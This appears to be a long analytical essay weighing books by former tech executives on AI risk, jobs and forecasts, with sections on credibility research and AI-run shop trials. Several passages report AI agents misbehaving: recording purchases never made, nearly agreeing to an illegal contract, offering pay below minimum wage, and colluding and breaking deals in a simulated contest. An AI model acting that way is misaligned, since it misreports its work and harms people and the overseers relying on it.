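In an unsigned review, a Kirkus Reviews critic calls Hoffman and Beato's *Superagency* "largely sophomoric" and objects to its comparisons. For example, Hoffman and Beato write that laws against robbery reduce muggings but don't guarantee that you'll never be mugged, and that AI regulation can't remove all risk either. The critic replies that the dangers in the two fields are quite different. Hoffman and Beato could fairly say they meant only that no rule is perfect, but few supporters of regulation think otherwise. The police also mostly deal with robbery after it happens, and that approach is little use against a harm that nobody survives.

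The same critic complains that the book promotes "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try a new technology without first asking for approval. Supporters have long recognized that this principle has limits. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, published a book defending it that includes a section on when precaution makes sense.

People Matters' *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?* is more favorable. It credits the book with clarity and conviction but finds that it leaves the hardest questions unanswered. Hoffman and Beato would probably accept this, because they say nobody can know exactly where AI will lead and society has to find out as it goes. Their answer is consistent, but it will not satisfy readers who want to know when Hoffman and Beato would stop.

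### Why Lee put jobs first

Lee began *AI Superpowers* (2018) with the contest between China and the United States, then told readers not to waste time worrying about who would win. According to IEEE Spectrum, he thought the "real AI crisis" would come from automation that wiped out whole categories of work in both countries. Strickland contrasts his view with apocalyptic accounts of AI in *AI's Threats to Jobs and Human Happiness Are Real*. Lee expected 15 to 20 years of disruption, followed by prosperity.

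He ranked the dangers this way because companies could already replace many workers with existing techniques, whereas machines that escaped human control would need abilities that nobody knew how to build. In *AI 2041* he guessed that human-level AI would take about a dozen more breakthroughs as large as deep learning, and noted that the field had produced only one in more than sixty years. Language models have weakened this argument, because they gained many new abilities as developers enlarged them, without a dozen separate breakthroughs.

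Lee linked unemployment to inequality through a feedback loop. A company with more data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. The profits therefore go to a few firms, mostly American and Chinese. Poorer countries also lose, because robots remove the advantage of cheap labour.

He also thought a monthly payment from the state would not repair the damage to people's sense of worth. In *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future*, he told the Asia Society that the Industrial Revolution had "brainwashed" people into judging themselves by their work. *AI Superpowers* describes how treatment for lymphoma changed his own priorities, and proposes that governments pay people to care for others, serve their communities or study.

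*AI 2041* makes these concerns concrete by pairing ten short stories by Chen Qiufan with Lee's explanations of the technology. In "The Golden Elephant", an Indian family's insurance premiums rise when the daughter grows close to a boy from a lower caste. The insurer's AI is designed to reduce the company's costs and has found a pattern in the data, though nobody told it to discriminate. This is a small example of Bostrom's problem of machines that pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted, but Lee treats it as a fault that better design and regulation can fix.

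### What Lee says now

Lee has become more worried about jobs. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, reports that in December 2026 he called his old estimate that AI could displace 40 per cent of jobs "very conservative", because language models and agents had advanced faster than he predicted. Some of the alarmed authors, by contrast, have softened their warnings. According to Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman, had by June walked back his remarks about the automation of white-collar work.

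Lee wants governments to tax the wealth AI creates and pass it to displaced workers. He admits this leaves out poor countries, which will have no AI tycoons to tax. In Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he advises workers to move into fields with little data, into jobs such as plumbing, where every house is different, and above all into work based on trust, such as nursing and teaching. This is sensible advice for one person, but if millions follow it, they will compete for the same jobs and may drive down pay unless somebody funds more of that work, as Lee proposed in 2018.

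Lee still thinks people will have to stay in charge. He told Fortune's conference that AI has a "fatal flaw" because nobody can hold it accountable, so every important task needs a person who answers for it. This is a legal and moral reason for human control, but it doesn't show that people will be able to keep it. Kabar's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* reports that he now also considers darker possibilities, including superintelligent models in the hands of bad actors and a society controlled as in Orwell's *1984*. He wants companies to answer for the technology's consequences through lawsuits and "accountability platforms" that would work much like financial regulation. He compares this to credit cards, where a company that loses money to fraud starts preventing it.

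Even in these scenarios, Lee mainly fears what people will do with the machines. A Brookings analysis partly supports his priorities, arguing that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their time on risks more urgent than the existential threat. But it adds that they need to understand that threat now, because protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence.

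### Zack Kass and the renaissance

Kass was one of OpenAI's first 100 employees, according to GRIP's *Zack Kass on today’s AI-driven renaissance*, and headed its go-to-market work, finding customers and getting products to them. Kass (2023) wrote that he had left to join the wider public debate, where he wanted to point out opportunities and caution against mistakes. His book, *The Next Renaissance*, came out in January 2026. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, he compares the arrival of AI with earlier periods of rapid progress and suggests that the future of work is less about losing jobs than about learning and adapting. Big Think's *Zack Kass* presents a stronger version of his view, that he believes AI will expand work.

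The comparison with the European Renaissance is encouraging about art and science but is little help in predicting wages. The printing press also spread during that period and contributed to the religious wars that worry Hoffman. Kass could answer that he uses the metaphor to describe the direction of change, without promising an easy transition. Lee would still ask who pays the displaced workers while they adapt.

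### Where they agree with the alarmed authors

Hoffman's argument against prohibition is almost the same as Suleyman's argument that containment fails. He and Beato write that it is hard for any group to "ban, constrain, or even just contain" a technology, harder for a nation and hardest for the whole world, because rivals want different futures. Gawdat made the same point with the prisoner's dilemma. CNA (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Hoffman also shares Schmidt's view of the contest. Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, reports Hoffman's claim that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek proves the United States must stay ahead.

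Both groups also expect rapid change and fear what terrorists and criminals could do with AI. Lee's tax on AI wealth resembles the tax on automation in Suleyman's ten steps. The groups disagree about what to do with a technology that nobody can stop. Hoffman would steer it by using it, while Suleyman would build controls even though he expects many to fail.

Slowing down may be easier than stopping, since it requires only a few companies to act. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until laboratories agree on safety standards. OpenAI, his employer, still aims to build an automated AI researcher in less than two years.

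## Whether a former executive's warning deserves trust

The former executives disagree about what to do, but each asks readers to listen partly because of a job he used to hold. That job matters when readers can't check a claim themselves, such as one about what a laboratory has built but not published, or how its managers behave when safety would cost them money. It doesn't affect whether an argument is valid, so Bostrom's reasoning about machine goals is equally strong whether Gawdat or a philosopher repeats it.

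### What an insider can add

Suleyman offers the best example of useful inside knowledge. *The Coming Wave* describes his long, failed attempt to give DeepMind a legal structure that would protect its social purpose from Google's commercial interests. It also describes Google's outside ethics council of 2019, which the company dissolved little more than a week after announcing it. Newspapers covered the council, but few people took part in the negotiations over DeepMind, so his account of them is evidence of how much a company will agree to restrict itself.

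Inside knowledge of the technology goes out of date quickly. The Atari software that impressed Gawdat in a confidential briefing had been described in *Nature* by 2015, six years before *Scary Smart* was published. Suleyman admired language models in early 2022, when most people ignored them, but this took judgement more than inside access, because OpenAI had described GPT-3 publicly in 2020.

A warning is also stronger evidence when the speaker stands to lose by giving it, because he is less likely to give it without good reason. Suppose an executive whose wealth depends on AI would have a 60 per cent chance of issuing a warning if the danger were serious and a 10 per cent chance if it were not. A reader who put the chance of serious danger at 20 per cent should raise it to 60 per cent after hearing him. Now suppose an author who profits from alarm would have a 90 per cent chance of issuing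 the warning if the danger were serious and a 60 per cent chance if it were not. The same reader should then raise his estimate only to about 27 per cent. Employees who resign and give up shares to speak come closest to the first case.

The calculation assumes that the reader would have heard from the former executive whether or not he was alarmed, which is rarely true of books. If 500 people have held comparable posts and only 1 per cent of them are alarmed, those five could still write enough books to make alarm look common among insiders. Hoffman and Lee found publishers for more hopeful books, so alarm is not the only view that gets published. But someone who worked at Google for ten years and noticed nothing unusual has little reason to write a book about it.

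### How listeners judge a speaker's motives

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed a theory of why speakers are persuasive when they argue against the position expected of them. In their theory, listeners ask themselves why a speaker holds his position. They may suspect knowledge bias, meaning that his background has distorted his view of the facts, or reporting bias, meaning that he is unwilling to say what he really thinks, perhaps because of who is listening. If he then says the opposite of what they expected, they tend to conclude that the facts led him to say it.

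In one experiment, students received a politician's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Some read that he had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters. Others read that he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. The speech was more persuasive when his background or audience had led students to expect the opposite view. A 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had similarly found that a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts but not when he argued for weaker ones.

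These experiments measured persuasion, which is a poor guide to truth. An audience that trusts people more for speaking against their own interests will also trust people who only seem to be doing so. A "former Google executive" who warns about AI gives that impression, like the businessman attacking the polluter, even if he sold his shares years ago and now earns his living from warnings.

Leaving a company mainly reduces reporting bias, because a former executive has no employer to offend. It does much less to reduce knowledge bias. Someone who has spent thirty years among engineers and investors may sincerely overrate technology's power to change society and underrate the laws, habits and shortages that slow it down.

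Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) divided credibility into expertise, bias and the point of view of the person judging. They asked people to estimate the value of used cars from valuations by sources who differed in mechanical knowledge and in whether they were friends of the buyer or the seller. More expert sources had more influence, and people who identified with the seller gave more weight to the high valuation. If readers judge warnings about AI in the same way, those who are already frightened will give more weight to the most frightening author, whatever the author's qualifications.

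### Recent experiments on the messenger

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give little evidence that the messenger makes a large difference, though none compared a former executive with anyone else. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text about AI's environmental benefits or harms, attributed at random to a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from -100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a news outlet. The source made a statistically clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be chance.

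The two sources in that experiment were very similar, however. The journalists were reporting what scientists had found, and neither source had an obvious financial interest. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to the question. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about a risk from AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Participants then rated its credibility and their own fear of AI. Zhang's description of the data gives no results. With about 106 people for each source, the experiment could detect large differences between sources but might miss small ones.

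Focus groups in the United States suggest that an event can persuade people who are not swayed by famous names. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which participants reacted to messages about AI risk as they heard them. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the researchers replaced the names with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and both groups found catastrophic risks much more plausible. But the researchers also changed other parts of the script and had no control group, so the improvement may not be due to the story alone. The three men are also current executives, and listeners may judge a former executive's motives differently.

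A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The trusted sources included university researchers, researchers at non-profit organizations, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One adult in five trusted nobody. A former executive who writes a book claims some of an academic's independence and some of a company insider's access. It is unclear which of these roles the public sees him in. Researchers could test this by giving people the same page of *Scary Smart* with different descriptions of its author.

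### Farrell's prodigal tech bro

Maria Farrell, who has long worked with digital-rights groups, objects to how much attention former technology executives receive when they turn against the industry. In *The Prodigal Techbro*, an essay for The Conversationalist (2020), she compares them to the biblical prodigal son, who wastes his inheritance and comes home to a feast while his dutiful brother gets nothing. The executives leave companies they now consider toxic, and newspapers, funders and conference organizers welcome them as experts on restraining those companies. Activists who never took the industry's money remain exhausted and little known. Farrell names several, including Nighat Dad, who defends freedom of expression online in Pakistan, and Gus Hosein, who has worked on technology and human rights for more than 20 years.

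Farrell sees a moral hazard in this, because few people will do the right thing from the start if they can take the money first and build a second career on a late conversion. She also finds the conversions too smooth. In the parable, the prodigal son ends up starving in a pigsty and decides to beg for a servant's place. Farrell says the executives leave this episode out, a point she repeats in *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (2020). One of her examples is Ross LaJeunesse, a former Google lobbyist who wrote that the company had changed. He had joined in 2008, when by Farrell's account Google was already avoiding taxes and hostile to privacy. She thinks the only change was that Google had begun to treat some insiders as it had always treated outsiders.

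Her essay appeared eighteen months before *Scary Smart* and is about privacy, monopoly and addictive design, but much of it still applies. Giansiracusa makes a similar complaint that *The Coming Wave* leaves out earlier critics. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, nine months before Gawdat's book came out. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices".

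The best reply is that a person can get more attention than he deserves and still be right. Farrell doesn't deny this. She wishes the converts well and says that movements consist of people who start far apart and converge. If publishers gave Gebru a larger platform, readers would have no new reason to disbelieve Suleyman.

But another of Farrell's charges does bear on reliability. She expects people who prospered in the industry to favour remedies that leave it largely as it is, and writes of the typical convert that "He is reassurance, not revolution." This is a fair description of Hoffman, whose main remedy is for more people to use AI products, and of Gawdat in 2021, when he asked the public to behave better and had little hope of changing the companies. It is a poor description of Suleyman, who wants governments to license the most powerful systems and tax automation, and of Schmidt,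 whose strategy would let states wreck each other's data centres.

### Vinsel's criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. In a post praising the essay, the AI researcher Yann LeCun (2023) defined criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and feeds on its advocates' hype. A critic who does this accepts a company's claim about how powerful its product is but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. The claim then reaches more people and appears to have the support of someone who has no wish to help the company. Vice's introduction to a podcast with Vinsel suggested that people predict ruin when they are selling something.

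In 2021, *Scary Smart* repeated Google's claim that an ordinary computer would need 10,000 years to match its quantum processor, although IBM had disputed this in 2019 and estimated two and a half days. Gawdat's story of the robot arms also makes Google's research sound more successful than Google's own scientists did.

People in the industry now accuse each other of something similar. Amodei warned of a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that the company gave only a few partners access. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he is not a neutral judge. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he praised Vinsel's essay, and Meta also had reasons to want people less afraid.

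If fear were such good marketing, more companies would use it, but Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out that the typical chief executive of a large technology company says AI will change the world for the better and that its risks are manageable. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) warns that talk of doom could backfire on the industry by encouraging voters to demand regulation. A warning can therefore help a company with investors, who may take it as a sign of a powerful product, but hurt it with voters, who may take it as a reason to oppose the next data centre.

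Vinsel's charge also applies only to critics who repeat exaggerated claims. A critic who repeats an accurate statement about what a machine can do is well informed, even if the company that made the machine said it first. The Hugging Face attack harmed another company, which makes it much better evidence of what a machine can do than a press release. Readers can use Vinsel's idea as a prompt to ask where an author got his facts, but it gives them no general reason to think the dangers are imaginary.

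### Whether talk of superintelligence diverts attention

Researchers who study the harms AI already does complain instead that talk of superintelligence draws attention, money and laws away from discrimination, lost privacy and poor working conditions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports this view. It also reports the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's objection that asking researchers for the probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called for an end to "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel similarly complained in 2024 that academics in his own field who denounce the harms of technology often go on to study fashionable inventions that few people use yet.

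Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that may never exist. The second is that if it does all this, it distracts from present harms.

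Swoboda and his colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, more simply than fear does. They add that more money could pay for work on both present and future problems. They also doubt that executives' self-interest discredits the warnings, since many academics, politicians and campaigners signed the best-known statement on extinction risk alongside them. Uuk, one of the colleagues, has a stake in the dispute too, because he works at the Future of Life Institute. The reply about executives is also weaker for books than for petitions, because a former executive's bestseller doesn't carry the signatures of many academics.

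Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw people's attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

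The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also diverted attention from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the ratings of people who saw no headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of comparisons.

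| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
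| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven ratings fell. The fall narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the diversion claim, in which fear of a distant catastrophe makes people care less about present problems.

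The experiments don't test other versions of the claim. Participants rating the dangers in the table didn't have to choose between them, but a parliament with time for one AI bill does. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings in the first two experiments, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Participants also answered after reading a few headlines, which is far less exposure than a book followed by years of podcasts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test that, researchers would have to follow budgets and bills over several years.

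If the diversion were real, it would make a warning harmful, but the warning could still be true. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that when the possible damage is great enough, even a small probability deserves serious attention. That is right, but it does not settle how much money to take from other problems to deal with the danger.

### What the four authors knew and what they stood to gain

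The distinction between knowledge bias and reporting bias suggests judging an author by what they did first-hand and what they stood to gain or lose.

| Author | What he did at first hand | What he stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Gawdat | Ran business operations at Google and Google X; watched research without doing it | Income from books and talks; later co-founded the AI start-up Emma.love |
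| Suleyman | Co-founded DeepMind and Inflection; directed applied AI and negotiated over company control | Stake in Inflection, which raised $1.3 billion in June 2023; head of Microsoft AI since March 2024 |
| Schmidt | Ran Google from 2001 to 2011; chaired a US government commission on AI and national security | Alphabet shares; investments in Anthropic, Inflection and defence technology |
| Hoffman | Sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023; used GPT-4 before its release; co-founded Inflection | Investments in OpenAI, Inflection and other AI companies; seat on Microsoft's board |

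The people with the best access to advanced AI also have the most money at stake. This is partly unavoidable, because companies show their unreleased systems mainly to their employees, investors and board members. An author with no financial interest will therefore usually know less.

Of the four, Gawdat was in the weakest position to observe the technology. He joined Google in 2007 to build its business in emerging markets and moved to Google X in 2013. He is a good witness to how a large company decides what to sell, but his account of how machines learn values needs the same checking as any journalist's. When he wrote *Scary Smart*, he had less money tied to AI than the other three, apart from any Alphabet shares he had kept. That has changed with his company Emma.love, which uses AI to help with relationships. He said in 2025 that three people had built it and that the work would once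 have taken 350 developers. His warnings about lost jobs are now partly first-hand, since he is describing jobs that his own company did not create.

Suleyman's interests are harder to judge. Inflection announced its $1.3 billion funding round about ten weeks before *The Coming Wave* appeared, and a book describing AI as the most powerful technology in history could help a company selling it. The audits and licences he supported would have cost Inflection money, but a well-funded company can afford such rules more easily than small newcomers can. His support for them is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, though nothing suggests that he was insincere.

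When Microsoft hired Suleyman in March 2024, it also took on most of Inflection's staff and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Since then he has spoken as a current executive. Gizmodo reports that AI chiefs, including Suleyman, recently stopped telling workers that machines would replace them and began to present AI as a helpful colleague. New evidence may have changed his mind about jobs. But his employer now has software to sell to those workers, so readers have more reason to suspect reporting bias in his 2026 statements than in the book.

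Schmidt has worked inside both companies and government, which gives him unusual authority on how they deal with each other. But he has also mixed the two roles. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the government's commission, which recommended more public spending on AI. His insistence that the United States must win the AI race fits his investments well. *Superintelligence Strategy* also accepts that rivals may sabotage leading AI projects, and advises against protecting those projects too heavily. His investments explain these positions least, since an investor in Anthropic has nothing obvious to gain from them.

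Hoffman's optimism is predictable from his investments, so readers learn little from the fact that he holds it and must judge his arguments alone. In January 2025, the month *Superagency* came out, he also launched Manas AI, a company that uses AI to discover drugs. His caution about publishing model weights also fits his investments, since OpenAI and Inflection kept the weights of their leading models private, though his eleven years on Mozilla's board might suggest he would favor openness. His early use of GPT-4 makes him more credible on how useful such systems are, but not on his doubts about superintelligence, which no present system could confirm.

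The four former executives are not independent of one another either. Hoffman and Schmidt both invested in Suleyman's company, Inflection, and praised his book. When three people with shares in the same company agree that its technology will transform the world, their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate judgements would be.

### What evidence would settle the matter

For Gawdat, the most useful evidence would be records from his time at Google. A dated email raising his fears before he left would show that he held them before he needed a subject for a book. Colleagues from the robotics project could say whether an arm picked up everything within days of its first success. If they confirmed his account, readers would have reason to trust his other stories about what he saw, but not his theory of machine ethics.

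Suleyman has made a promise that outsiders could one day check. If Microsoft stopped a profitable system because he judged it too dangerous, and let independent evaluators see why, that would be much stronger evidence than his book that his warning deserves trust. His talk of containment would look like marketing if the company released a system that violated Microsoft's own published code. His record of predictions also matters, as it does for the other three.

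Schmidt could remove much of the doubt by publishing a full list of his holdings in AI and defence, with dates. Readers could then check it against his advice to see whether he ever recommended a policy that would lose him money. Hoffman has not committed in advance to what would persuade him to stop a release. He could name an event, such as an AI system repeatedly hiding its actions from its developers, and readers could then watch what he says about OpenAI and Microsoft if it happens.

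## How the books' forecasts have held up

Readers can check an author's predictions without access to a company's files. The scores below cover only forecasts with a time limit, taken literally and timed from when the author published or spoke. A forecast that gives a range, such as three to five years, counts as missed only after the last year has passed. "Too vague" means that reasonable people could disagree about whether the forecast had come true by its due date. Some forecasts come from interviews and talks, where the authors give dates more freely than in their books.

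| Author | Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | AI turns $100,000 into $1 million with "a few minor human interventions" | 2023 | 2024 | Missed |
| Suleyman | AI does the same "fully autonomously" | 2023 | 2026–2028 | Not yet due |
| Suleyman | Dexterous robots at the price of a microwave | 2023 | 2043 | Not yet due |
| Suleyman | AI pursuing its own aims becomes a real concern | About 2023 | 2031–2035 | Not yet due |
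| Gawdat | Machines smarter than people | 2021 | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Gawdat | Machines "a billion times smarter" than people | 2021 | 2049 | Too vague |
| Gawdat | AGI | After the book | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Gawdat | A dystopia of 12 to 15 years begins | 2025 | 2027 | Too vague |
| Gawdat | The world becomes unrecognizable | 2026 | End of 2027 | Too vague |
| Lee | AI technically able to do 40 to 50 per cent of American jobs | 2018 | 2028–2038 | Not yet due |
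| Schmidt | AI replaces "the vast majority of programmers" | April 2025 | April 2026 | Missed |
| Schmidt | AGI | April 2025 | 2028–2030 | Not yet due |

None of the twelve forecasts has come true so far, but only two have reached their deadlines. An early count consists mostly of the boldest claims, because those have the shortest deadlines. Hoffman is not included because he rarely gives dates. He expects a medical assistant on every smartphone, for example, but doesn't say by when.

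### A million dollars on Amazon

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. By 2023 chatbots could imitate human writing, and Suleyman thought it "totally unclear" whether passing Turing's test was a meaningful milestone, according to Fortune (2023). He wanted to test what a system can do, so his "Modern Turing Test" gives an AI $100,000 to turn into $1 million. According to a report quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, the AI would find a business opportunity, design a product, look for a manufacturer on a site such as Alibaba, and sell the goods on Amazon or Walmart's website with a listing it had written.

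In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman proposes a test in which an AI has "a few months" to turn $100,000 into $1 million on Amazon. He expected an AI to pass with minor human help within a year of the book, and "probably fully autonomously within three to five years". The first deadline passed in September 2024. According to the report in Language Log, he expected success within two years, a deadline that would have passed in mid-2025. Nobody has announced a success, although any AI company that managed it would have good reason to. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Suleyman still called it the next big milestone in January 2026. The wording quoted there requires the agent to make the money "legally", but no longer mentions Amazon or a few months.

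To pass the test, an AI would have to increase its money tenfold in six months, or by about 47 per cent every month. Very few human sellers achieve that, so an AI could fail and still be competent at selling. The book's instruction to "make" $1 million is also ambiguous. If it means revenue rather than profit, an AI could pass by selling a million dollars' worth of goods at a loss.

No company seems to have published a trial exactly like this. The closest trials with real money involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents. In 2025 it helped Anthropic put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The shop did so poorly at first that Anthropic wrote in *Project Vend* that "we would not hire Claudius", its name for the shopkeeper. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second attempt that went much better, with few weeks of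 losses. This attempt used newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

The sums were small, however. A message from a second AI agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive, put revenue for the quarter so far at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000. People still checked every purchase and stocked the shelves. They also had to step in when the agents were about to agree to a type of onion contract that American law has banned since 1958, and when the shopkeeper agent offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage. Both incidents are relevant to Suleyman's use of the word "legally". When Wall Street Journal reporters tried the system, they persuaded it to give its stock away. According to Futurism, it had started with $1,000 and its purchases included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

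In a later trial with the same stake as Suleyman's test, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit from Andon Market, a shop the company opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, from the Ukrainian site bzh.life, puts the rent at $7,500 a month and reports Luna's estimate that the shop needs to take about $500 a day to break even.

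Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco store, had $60,000 left after five months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that sales lagged far behind the cost of running the AI. The clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself and the AI had a checklist. Luna had also lost track of the staff handbook it had written. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it dismissed an employee for repeated lateness only after people reminded it of the rules.

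AI agents do better in simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs also designed, an agent runs one simulated vending machine for a year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a larger task, with 20 machines, one warehouse and a fee for every restocking visit. It bases customer demand on six months of sales records from a real vending company.

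| Trial | Start | End | Multiple | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's test | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 | A few months |
| Andon Market (real shop) | $100,000 | $60,000 | 0.6 | Five months |
| Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | $500 | About $8,000 | 16 | One simulated year |
| AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol | 40,000 yuan | 309,350 yuan | 7.7 | 180 simulated days |
| AutoVend, simple program without AI | 40,000 yuan | 210,970 yuan | 5.3 | 180 simulated days |
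| AutoVend, Kimi K3 | 40,000 yuan | 91,520 yuan | 2.3 | 180 simulated days |

GPT-6.1 Sol came close to Suleyman's tenfold gain, but much of that reflects the generous setting. The machines were already in place with customers nearby, and a program that followed standard stock-control rules multiplied its money more than fivefold, beating four of the five AI models. The models also showed little sign of learning from experience. In 13 of 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly late in the period than early in it. One model ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse and had sold none for weeks.

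These results make it hard to accept a claim by Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, who told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he didn't think humans could do much better than AI at running a vending machine. He may be right about one machine in a friendly office. But when about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to another of his agents at once, it recorded some purchases it had never made, then ordered everything the night before the event. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a simulated contest in which the best model finished the year with $11,182 on average. Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the version without competitors.

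None of the trials required an AI to invent a product, have it made and sell it online. A physical shop may also be harder to run than an Amazon listing, because it needs staff and passing customers. Andon Market's losses therefore don't show whether Suleyman's second forecast will fail. The forecast runs until September 2028, and the models are improving quickly.

### Robots at the price of a microwave

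Suleyman also imagines robots as dexterous as people that take instructions in plain English and cost as much as a microwave. He calls this "utterly inevitable over a twenty-year horizon", meaning by 2043. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household robot, at $20,000, and planned to have its staff guide the robot remotely through chores it couldn't yet do. To match a $100 microwave by 2043, the price would have to halve about every two years and four months. Computer chips have improved faster than that for decades, but a robot also needs motors, gears and hands, which get cheaper more slowly, so it could take longer than Suleyman's "utterly inevitable" allows.

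### A billion times smarter

*Scary Smart* predicts that machines will overtake people in intelligence by 2029 and be a billion times smarter by 2049. Nobody can check the second forecast, because no scale exists for measuring it. IQ tests rank people against each other and have no zero point, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. For the same reason, an IQ test could not show that a machine is a billion times smarter than a person.

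Ratios do make sense for some properties of a machine, such as its speed or memory. A billion is about thirty doublings, so a quantity that doubled every eleven months from 2021 would grow a billionfold by 2049. Kurzweil, on whom Gawdat relies, had extrapolated computing power to predict a billionfold gain for 2045. But a computer that runs a billion times faster doesn't necessarily give more accurate answers.

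METR, an organization that tests AI systems, offers a better measure. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI can complete half the time. On this scale, a billionfold improvement from one minute would be about 1,900 years, and nobody could set or mark a test that long.

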